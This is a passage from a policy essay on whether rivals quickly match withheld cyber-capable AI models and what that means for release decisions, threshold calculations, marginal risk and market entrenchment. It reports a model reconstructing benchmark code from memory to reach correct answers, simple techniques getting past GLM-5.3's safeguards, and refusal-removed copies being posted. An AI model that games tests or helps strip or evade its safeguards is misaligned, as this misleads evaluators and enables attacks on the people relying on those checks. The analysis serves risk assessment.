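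A model's score may also reflect memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, so it could find the planted flaw by looking for differences. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates scores generally. It distorts a comparison between two models only if one relies on it more than the other.

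The software built around a model also affects results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting a common type of website flaw, while two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. A rival that matches a model may still lack the tools built around it, although attackers can also build tools for an open-weight model.

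Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are closer to closed models than public benchmarks imply. Security researchers report in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* that GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, beat Opus 4.6 on their private test of ten break-ins. The test used flaws the researchers had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. CAISI also measured the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but an attacker choosing between publicly available products might get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger hosted one that blocks the request.

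### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a rival matching a withheld capability began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for withholding it. In an earlier experiment on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

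Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers compared the two models a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), against 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance.

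Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models, but it gains little from announcing that a rival has almost caught up with a model it considered too dangerous to release. Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large advance. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

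None of these outside results shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview in every respect. Exactly doubling GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score would give about 43%, well below Mythos Preview's 57%. Z.ai's best-known result is GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, which put it ahead of Fable 5. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that CyberGym tests whether models can find flaws that are already known. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

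The answer also depends on what counts as a match. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts in July, and Moonshot published the weights later that month, less than four months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can attack many companies and doesn't mind setting off alarms, but a spy with one chance at a well-defended target needs a more reliable model.

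*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of its model of the same name, says that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Z.ai also says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Another well-resourced developer could presumably have started from GLM-5.2's published weights in June and made similar gains. This shortens the time rivals would likely need to match a withheld capability, but it also means that weights can become much more dangerous after publication than any test showed beforehand.

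Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work and has trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the version on Z.ai's servers. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 never refused in Irregular's 13 scenarios.

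CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most requests that were openly malicious but never refused to work step by step on an exploit. A rival's open release may therefore be as capable as a hosted model but have weaker safeguards, so harm can rise sharply after the release even if people have used equally capable hosted models for months.

### What the delay bought

Anthropic used the months before GLM-5.3 to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Chmura lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the partners. Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

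There appears to be no public count of how many of those vulnerabilities have been fixed, and that number matters more. Someone has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and get users to install it. Chmura expected this work to become the bottleneck, and notes that Anthropic thought securing critical infrastructure might take years. She also thought other developers would probably reach comparable abilities within 3 to 12 months, and they did.

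Raw counts can also mislead. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that when CyberGym's researchers looked for new flaws, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Glasswing's partners may have checked their findings much more thoroughly, but the example shows why many discoveries need not mean many repairs.

A patch protects only the people who install it. In ExploitBench, the model receives a vulnerable version of a program and the patch that fixes it, and has to work out an attack. Real attackers can do the same with published patches. A model as good at this as GLM-5.3 makes it more dangerous to leave updates uninstalled, including those that came out of Glasswing. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues that AI can find and repair flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part that remains is getting the repairs onto people's machines.

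Glasswing probably still achieved something substantial. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that in July the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. AI tools probably found them, though nobody has confirmed it. If defenders repaired a flaw before late August, GLM-5.3 cannot help anyone exploit it on an updated machine.

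According to Blanco, Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only mild evidence against predictions of a wave of attacks, since misuse can go unnoticed for months, as it may have in the OALABS case.

Lambert compares the alarm over Mythos with the alarm in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Those fears faded, but they were mostly about disinformation, which Lambert says had other bottlenecks. He considers the danger to computer networks far more tangible. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to distrust vague warnings, but it is weak evidence about a model that has already built working exploits.

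### How rivals catch up

Rivals can match a withheld model by developing the capability themselves, building on published work, or using distillation (training their own model on another model's outputs). A developer can take some steps to prevent distillation but can do very little about the other two.

Lambert thinks most hacking skill comes from being extremely good at programming, which developers can teach models using public code. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. Neither method requires access to Mythos Preview. Every open-weight release gives other developers a model to study and build on. Uren cites a 2025 interview in which Z.ai's director of product said Chinese companies publish their models partly to contribute to research and partly to win acceptance abroad.

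People disagree about how much of the catching up comes from distillation. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, replied that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect, and expects distillation to matter less as training methods change. Moonshot could have distilled American models extensively and still done most of the important work itself.

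The comparison of GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion. Z.ai allegedly distilled GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6, yet GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on a private hacking test. Imitation alone would not normally produce that result, so if the allegation is true, Z.ai's own training probably added a good deal of capability.

Mythos Preview is a useful test because the public never had access to it. Z.ai had few opportunities to collect its outputs, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits in under five months. Z.ai could have learned from other hosted models, but the case suggests that withholding one model from the public does not by itself keep its abilities out of rivals' reach for long. If distillation turns out to be important, a developer that hosts a model for six months to learn whether it is dangerous also gives rivals that long to copy it.

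### What it costs to run a matching model

Published weights are useful only to people who can run them. Lambert argued in April that an open-weight model on the scale of Mythos would be far too large to run on a laptop. He guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need around 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and might still run slowly. He thought such a model would help the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He stressed that his estimates were rough.

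The UK AI Security Institute reports much lower costs. An attempt at the 32-step attack, using 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on narrow tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.3 shares GLM-5.2's base model, so it should need similar hardware. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40.

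Lambert estimated the price of a whole cluster of chips, while the institute and Anthropic used the advertised prices of developers who spread that cost over many customers. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy hardware and will pay more than $46, though a rented cluster can run many attacks in a day.

Professional criminals can afford even Lambert's figure. Uren reports that the US Justice Department links the hacking group Scattered Spider to over 100 break-ins and more than $100 million in ransom payments, an average of roughly $1 million per break-in. A day on Lambert's cluster would cost 1% of that average.

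High running costs would restrict misuse of the developer's own weights as much as misuse of an equivalent rival model, so they are not a reason to think that a rival's release matters less. In the release calculation, they lower h, the monthly harm of a dangerous open model, but do not change the catch-up time.

### Catch-up time in the release calculation

The baseline threshold of 1 in 950 assumed that a dangerous open model would go on adding harm for 60 months. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after six months, most of that harm would happen anyway, so T falls from 60 to 6. With the other baseline values, publishing now is better only if the odds of a missed danger are below

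6 / [1 × 100 × (6 − 3)] = 6/300 = **1/50**

This is 19 times as lenient as the baseline, a much larger change than jailbreaks or weight theft are likely to cause. By the 3/n rule, a developer relying on its record alone would need about 150 comparable releases without a missed danger instead of 2,850.

A rival's open release brings the benefits of openness as well as the harm. If it comes before the planned wait is over, users lose those benefits only until then, so the calculation should count only that shorter loss. The table includes this correction.

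| Months until a rival matches the model (T) | Benefit lost by waiting if safe | Harm avoided if dangerous | Publish now only if the odds of danger are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | No threshold, because waiting avoids no harm |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 1 in 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 300 | 1 in 50 |
| 7 | 6 | 400 | About 1 in 67 |
| 10 | 6 | 700 | About 1 in 117 |
| 18 | 6 | 1,500 | 1 in 250 |
| 60 | 6 | 5,700 | 1 in 950 |

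As the catch-up time rises from 4 to 7 months, the UK institute's range, the threshold falls from 1 in 25 to 1 in 67. Small differences matter because noticing the danger takes three months, and waiting protects people only in the months after that. Faster testing would also lower the threshold considerably. If the developer noticed the danger after one month instead of three, a six-month catch-up time would give a threshold of about 1 in 83.

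Rivals also reduce the loss from mistaken caution. If a false alarm kept a safe model closed for all 60 months, users would lose 60 units of benefit in the baseline, but only six if a rival published an equally useful model after six months.

The calculation also needs correcting for improved defences. If defenders use the interval to repair weaknesses, the rival's model will do less harm when it arrives. Without those repairs, it would do 5,400 units of harm over the remaining 54 months. Repairs that reduced this by 5% would avoid another 270 units, about as much harm as waiting prevents directly, and would tighten the threshold from 1 in 50 to 1 in 95. A 10% reduction would tighten it to 1 in 140.

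The reduction has to be measured against what defenders would have achieved if the developer had published immediately. Many more defenders would then have had the model for the same six months, but so would attackers. Glasswing's partners could make repairs, funded by credits from Anthropic, before criminals had an equivalent model, but most defenders were not partners. If excluding them left the world's software slightly worse protected and raised later harm by 5%, waiting would avoid only 30 units in total and the threshold would loosen to 1 in 5. One of the most important unknowns in the calculation is therefore whether selective early access works better than general access. A count of Glasswing's completed repairs would help to settle it.

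The measured catch-up times apply to a developer at the frontier. A company whose model is only slightly better than existing open-weight models may have weeks rather than months before someone matches it. The formula also treats the rival's release as fixed, which is a moral assumption as well as a forecast.

Catch-up times are based on abilities that testers know how to measure, but the formula concerns a danger that testing missed. A rival's model could match the first on every hacking benchmark without sharing a hidden danger in another area, such as biology. Users would then get the benefits from the rival's model, but only the first model would have the danger, and the threshold would return to 1 in 950. If there were an even chance that the rival's model shared the danger, waiting would avoid 3,000 units of harm on average, and the threshold would be 1 in 500.

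## Does it matter that someone else will release an equivalent?

A developer that expects rivals to catch up can argue that its own release adds little because someone else will soon release an equivalent. The forecast that rivals will catch up is fairly good. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 about where the best closed models stood half a year earlier. The conclusion that the release adds little is less secure, because it also depends on what rivals publish and on whether a developer is justified in treating their future choices as settled.

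### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures it against closed models and older technologies such as web search. The comparison should include an equivalent model that anyone can already download, but not one that a rival may publish later, because a developer that points to future rivals is relying on a prediction. Thinking Machines made the right comparison when it tested Inkling against open-weight models already in circulation.

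Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They proposed a six-part framework, which can be applied to an attack on the Firefox browser.

1. Identify the threat. A criminal takes a security fix that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has published but not yet sent to users. The criminal works out which flaw it repairs and builds a web page that steals files and saved passwords from visitors.
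2. Estimate the risk without open models. Skilled people could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw, but this takes time and expertise.
3. List the existing defences. Browsers update automatically and partly isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. Hosts of closed models block many requests to build exploits.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report experiments by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. About $1,000 of computing was enough for an attack.
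5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Mozilla could ship fixes faster, or keep their code private until the update is ready. Both measures would work whatever model the attacker used.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page, and nobody knows how many criminals would try, or how many could have got the same help from a closed model.

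GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have added a real risk of this kind, though it could shrink quickly if Mozilla changed its release process. Fasano and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the model in general, that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, although defenders can use the same abilities.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. People can easily mistake this for a finding that the risk is low. Their framework describes what evidence to look for but not who has to produce it.

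### Small increases that add up

The result also depends on the order of releases. If another developer had published an equally capable model a week before GLM-5.3, the answer to the fourth question would have been close to "none", even though attackers would have ended up with the same abilities.

Bengio and colleagues object that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the current risk of serious cyberattacks by no more than 5%, and expected harm starts at 100 units a year. If each release adds the full 5%, expected harm is 163 units after ten releases and 265 after twenty. Every release passed the test, but the risk more than doubled because each one became part of the baseline for the next. Twenty releases may not take long, since Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight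 models from a sixteen-month period, though many of those probably added no danger.

A government could instead measure every release against a fixed starting point. If it allowed a total increase of 20%, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would fail because it would raise the total to about 122 units. This limits the total, but it can seem unfair to the fourth developer, whose model is no worse than the other three. Blocking that model also prevents only the last 5% increase. Accumulated risk is therefore a better reason for a limit shared by all developers than for blocking only the last one.

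Defences can accumulate too. If defenders cut the risk by 5% between releases, total risk would stay almost level. Anyone who accepts a series of small increases in risk needs evidence that defenders are making such cuts.

### When "someone else would do it" is an excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did the work, but argues that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover took the argument seriously because he thought consequences matter morally, but he warned that people who use it tend to overlook side effects, including their influence on others.

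The excuse that someone else will release an equivalent model works when the equivalent is certain to appear, arrives at the same time and is just as harmful. After Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2, several people uploaded copies, so anyone who then uploaded another gave misusers almost nothing they lacked. Publishing a frontier model ahead of its rivals is different because an equivalent may arrive much later or not at all.

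Even if someone else will release an equivalent, an earlier open release gives attackers the model months sooner and defenders less time to make repairs. In the release calculation, where a rival's equivalent comes six months later, hosting the model first would avoid 300 units of harm.

The substitute's quality matters because it may be weaker, more expensive to run, or trained without the most dangerous data. It may also be more dangerous. Criminals can choose whichever published model suits them, so a second dangerous model adds harm only if it helps them do something they could not do with the first.

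A developer's example may influence whether the rival publishes at all. Earlier, the calculation treated the rival's release as certain, which gave a threshold of 1 in 50. If there is a 10% chance that no rival ever publishes an equivalent, the harm that waiting avoids is

0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 5,700 = 840 units

and the threshold becomes 6/840, or 1 in 140. Even a 1% chance moves it to 1 in 59. A developer whose restraint made a rival's release just 10 percentage points less likely would nearly triple the harm that waiting avoids.

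The excuse has another problem when every developer uses it. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and publishing either would cause 6,000 units of harm. Each expects the other to publish and concludes that its own release adds no harm, so both publish. Each is right about its own marginal effect, but together they cause all the harm. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

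Glover also gave an example about small contributions. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each steals one bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thought each bandit was still responsible for a share of the harm. Developers whose releases each add 5% are in a similar position.

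These arguments show that a developer cannot escape responsibility by pointing to a rival, but not that restraint will help. If the rival is certain to publish regardless, holding back protects nobody after the rival's release, and honest users go without the model until then. Parfit's reasoning applies best to developers who could realistically coordinate.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who all want to avoid harm can release too many dangerous models. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether the action is a good idea. The action then happens if the most optimistic person favours it, and that person is often mistaken.

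Suppose five developers have equivalent models that are in fact dangerous. Each tests its own model and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9⁵ = **41%**

With ten developers, the chance would be 65%. To bring the chance for a group of five back down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its error rate to about 2%, so each would need a stricter standard than a single developer acting alone.

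A developer that disagrees with the others also has reason to doubt its own tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's judgement is right 90% of the time. If one developer judges the model safe and the other four judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation share their reasons, or defer to the group, before acting alone. If the five developers pooled their results and followed the majority, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to just under 1%.

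Real developers differ from these five in ways that weaken the argument. Many use the same benchmarks, so they are likely to miss the same dangers. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of a wrong release would be 10% however many developers there were, and a vote would not help. A rival's decision not to release its weights may also be weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because a company that sells hosted access has commercial reasons to keep them private. Developers would have to share their test results to learn what their rivals had found about safety.

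The same calculation shows how much one developer can achieve alone. If one of the five never publishes a dangerous model and the others carry on as before, the chance of a wrong release falls from 41% to 34%. That is a useful reduction, about two-thirds of the 10 percentage points that the same caution would gain if the other four never published one either. But if each of the other four had a 50% chance of publishing, one developer's caution would reduce the total only from 94.4% to 93.8%. Caution by one developer achieves least when the others are careless, which is the situation that critics of the irreversibility argument usually have in mind.

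The curse can also cause excessive restriction. If any one of several governments could block a release for everyone, the most pessimistic government would decide, and a false alarm in one country would be enough to stop the release. The June order against Fable 5 worked somewhat like this, since users worldwide lost access because of one government's concern.

### Could restraint hand influence to another country?

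For governments, the rival is often another country, and they worry about more than the harm its model might do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban on open-weight models would leave the market for them to China, whose companies already make most of the capable ones. Closed American models could not win that market back, because open models are often cheaper, and businesses like being able to modify them and keep their data private. Chinese developers would then set the safety standards for models used around the world.

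The events of June offer some support. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government's order, promising businesses access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither could have trained a model in a day or two, so the order did not create these alternatives, though it did give foreign customers a reason to want them.

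Hedlin also thinks that publishing American models would improve safety directly. He expects American researchers to be best placed to remove dangerous abilities from open models and to build safeguards that users can't easily strip out, partly because the US has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. His argument resembles a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in which a chemist called George is offered a job in weapons research and is told that a more zealous man will take it unless he accepts.

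However, publishing one model does not make another unavailable. A safer American model might replace a Chinese one in a bank or a hospital, but a criminal who wants help with an attack can still download the Chinese model. The argument is strong when the concern is who supplies honest users, but much weaker when the concern is misuse. If the American model had an undetected danger, criminals could exploit both models.

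The argument also doesn't require a lax standard of evidence. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. A country can follow that policy and still have each model hosted before its weights are released. The release calculation should count only the influence lost during the wait, as part of the lasting losses from waiting (L). A delay of weeks probably sacrifices little influence, though a ban could sacrifice a great deal. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, and the model still roughly tied with Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model, on an index of benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

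#### The reach of export controls

The US has to choose between safety and influence because its legal powers are much too narrow to stop developers in other countries from publishing. The June order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic is an American company and controlled the servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

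Controls on published weights would have little existing regulation to build on. The Biden administration's rules on exporting model weights explicitly covered only closed models, and the next administration scrapped them before companies had to comply. An article in Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, predicts that controls on open models would be porous and would damage American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a form of release to match, which is close to what proponents of the irreversibility argument want.

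Hardware is easier to control than files. According to another Just Security article, limits on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, although they can no longer determine who leads in AI. These delays could lengthen the catch-up time, and even a few extra months would tighten the threshold considerably. But the US government can't count on hardware controls to stop a release by a company that already has the chips it needs, as Z.ai evidently did.

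#### Do Chinese developers respond to shared norms?

The claim that American caution is pointless assumes that Chinese developers will publish regardless. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the company delayed releasing the weights out of concern about the model's improved hacking skills. Z.ai also helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues that calls for such caution.

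The change in procedure had limited results. Z.ai still published a model whose safeguards failed against simple techniques in most of Anthropic's tests. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* adds that several developers posted versions with the refusals removed within days, according to Anthropic. Two weeks of testing may be enough to confirm that a model is good at hacking, but it leaves little time to respond. Moonshot waited only eleven days with Kimi K3. Nobody outside Z.ai knows whether any result would have persuaded the company to keep the weights private.

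Chinese developers have reasons to care about foreign opinion. If they publish partly to win acceptance abroad, as Z.ai's director of product has said, a serious attack traced to one of their models would set them back. Hedlin thinks negotiations over common standards would go better if both the United States and China published leading open models, because each would then be giving up something comparable. An American proposal to restrict a kind of model that only China makes would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. Hedlin's argument is plausible, but following it would add to the releases that the standards are supposed to limit.

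Z.ai's behaviour suggests that rivals respond somewhat to norms, and that they are more willing to delay a release than to cancel it. American developers therefore have some reason to set an example, but not enough evidence to assume that others will follow it.

### The dispute over harm from GLM-5.3

These arguments all assume that an equivalent model does serious harm once someone publishes it. GLM-5.3 is the best test so far, because it nearly matched a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. In his essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (6 October 2026), Nathan Lambert took the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 as evidence that the feared harm had not appeared.

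Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He expected that this would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly increasing the danger. According to Blanco, he also observed that public evidence links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed later that month, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his essay but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period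 of instability but not collapse.

Part of the dispute is about what people had warned would happen. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Three months without a disaster counts against a prediction of immediate disaster, but hardly at all against a statement that severe harm is possible.

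#### Incidents since the essay

Two attacks reported in October involved AI, but neither has a public link to GLM-5.3. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reported on 1 October that an AI agent had broken into DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteers who find and report security flaws. The agent used two previously unknown flaws in a helpdesk program, took full control within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. The speed is good evidence that the attack was automated, but the agent could have run on either an open or a hosted model.

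The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives more detail about an attack that researchers observed on 25 October. It describes the findings of Dream, an Israeli security company that suspects a group linked to China. The attackers found about 19,000 exposed firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets in four countries and took full control of 25 servers, three of which belonged to a network affiliated with the US government.

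Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and set up an AI hacking tool to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The attackers therefore seem to have used a closed American model alongside models from Chinese companies that publish their weights. These findings do not show how much each model contributed, or whether the attackers ran the Chinese models themselves or paid for hosted access. The attack is evidence that capable groups use whatever models are available, which makes it hard to blame any one release.

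#### What silence can show

The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is reassuring only to the extent that such attacks were likely to come to light. Suppose someone in August gave the model a 50% chance of causing a serious rise in attacks. If such a rise had a 90% chance of producing public evidence that named the model, finding none would lower their estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, their estimate would still be about 44%.

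For ordinary crime, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Anyone running GLM-5.3 on private hardware leaves no records with a host. Investigators usually learn which model an attacker used only when they recover the attacker's files, as they did in the Dream and OALABS cases. Closed models dominate the public evidence partly because their hosts watch for abuse and publish what they find. Saxe expects attackers to use open models for long romance and investment scams that need little human help. Victims of these scams would rarely know that a model was involved or which one it was.

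By early December the weights had also been public for only a little over three months, and the OALABS attacker may have gone unnoticed for longer than that.

However, everyone would know if criminals had carried out a very large attack, such as shutting down power grids or hospitals across a country, whatever model they had used. Lambert's evidence is therefore fairly good against predictions that a model like GLM-5.3 would quickly cripple public infrastructure, but weak against predictions of more theft, fraud and espionage. It has no bearing on biological weapons, where a single successful attack could matter more than all the attacks so far.

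Researchers could avoid some of the difficulty by studying attacks in general instead of trying to identify the model behind each one. The Firefox experiments suggest measuring the time between the publication of a security fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. If that time fell sharply after August, attackers would probably be using AI to study fixes, as Ament and colleagues did. But closed models improved over the same months, so researchers could not tell how much of the fall was due to open release.

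## Can prolonged withholding entrench power?

A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but by then it may hold power that publication would not undo. While the weights are private, the developer can spend its hosting revenue on more computing power, learn from how people use the model, and become harder to replace. If critics are right about this entrenchment, withholding is only partly reversible, and those who argue for delay have to account for that risk.

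### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Economists use the term path dependence when an outcome depends on early events, even trivial ones, as well as on the merits of the options. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road, but each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone joins it, and paying a few drivers to change sides would then have no effect on the outcome.

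The cause of entrenchment is increasing returns, meaning that the more people adopt something, the more it offers the next adopter. Arthur modelled two technologies competing for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but all of them also value the improvements that come from previous customers' adoption.

The same model can describe the choice between hosted and open AI, here with invented numbers. Each customer gets 10 points from the kind they prefer, 5 from the other kind, and 2 more for every earlier customer who chose the same kind. At first, people follow their preferences. But if hosted models get three customers ahead, their 6 extra points outweigh a 5-point preference for open ones, and every later customer chooses a hosted model. Open models would win in the same way if they got three customers ahead.

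If open and closed models are both available from the start, each kind has an even chance of taking the whole market. Withholding the weights while the first customers choose changes those chances.

| Customers who choose before the weights are published | Chance that hosted models take the whole market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose each earlier customer of open models added 3 points to their value instead of 2. After ten customers have chosen hosted models, a newcomer who prefers hosted models gets 30 points, but would have got 35 from an open model if the first ten had chosen open models. No newcomer can reach that outcome alone, because the first person to choose an open model gets at most 10 points.

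Reversing a lead also takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. When hosted models are three customers ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 point would win over someone who prefers open models, but it would take more than 35 points when they are twenty ahead. Arthur (1989) points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make the problem worse. A business that expects open models to stay behind has a reason to build around a hosted one now.

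In Arthur's model, customers choose once and never switch, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. He also notes that both technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption level off. Whether AI resembles his model therefore depends on how long those gains keep growing and how easily customers can switch.

### Sources of increasing returns in AI

The most visible advantage is money. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). A company can spend that money on chips, train a better model with them and earn more from it.

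In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball expect the leading American companies to pull further ahead in computing power, data and talent, and Ball expects these advantages to compound. Lambert wonders why this hasn't happened faster. By his rough guess, those companies spend ten times as much as Chinese developers and get only slightly better models. Months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which is further evidence that money alone doesn't secure a lead.

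Hosts can also see how people use their models and where the models fail. This should help hosts improve their next models, but there appears to be no public measurement of how much.

Customers may find it hard to leave a provider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a user's chat history and the personalisation built on it do not transfer easily to another provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that switching can become harder even while prices fall. A company that has built its software around one model has to retest and readjust that software before it can use another.

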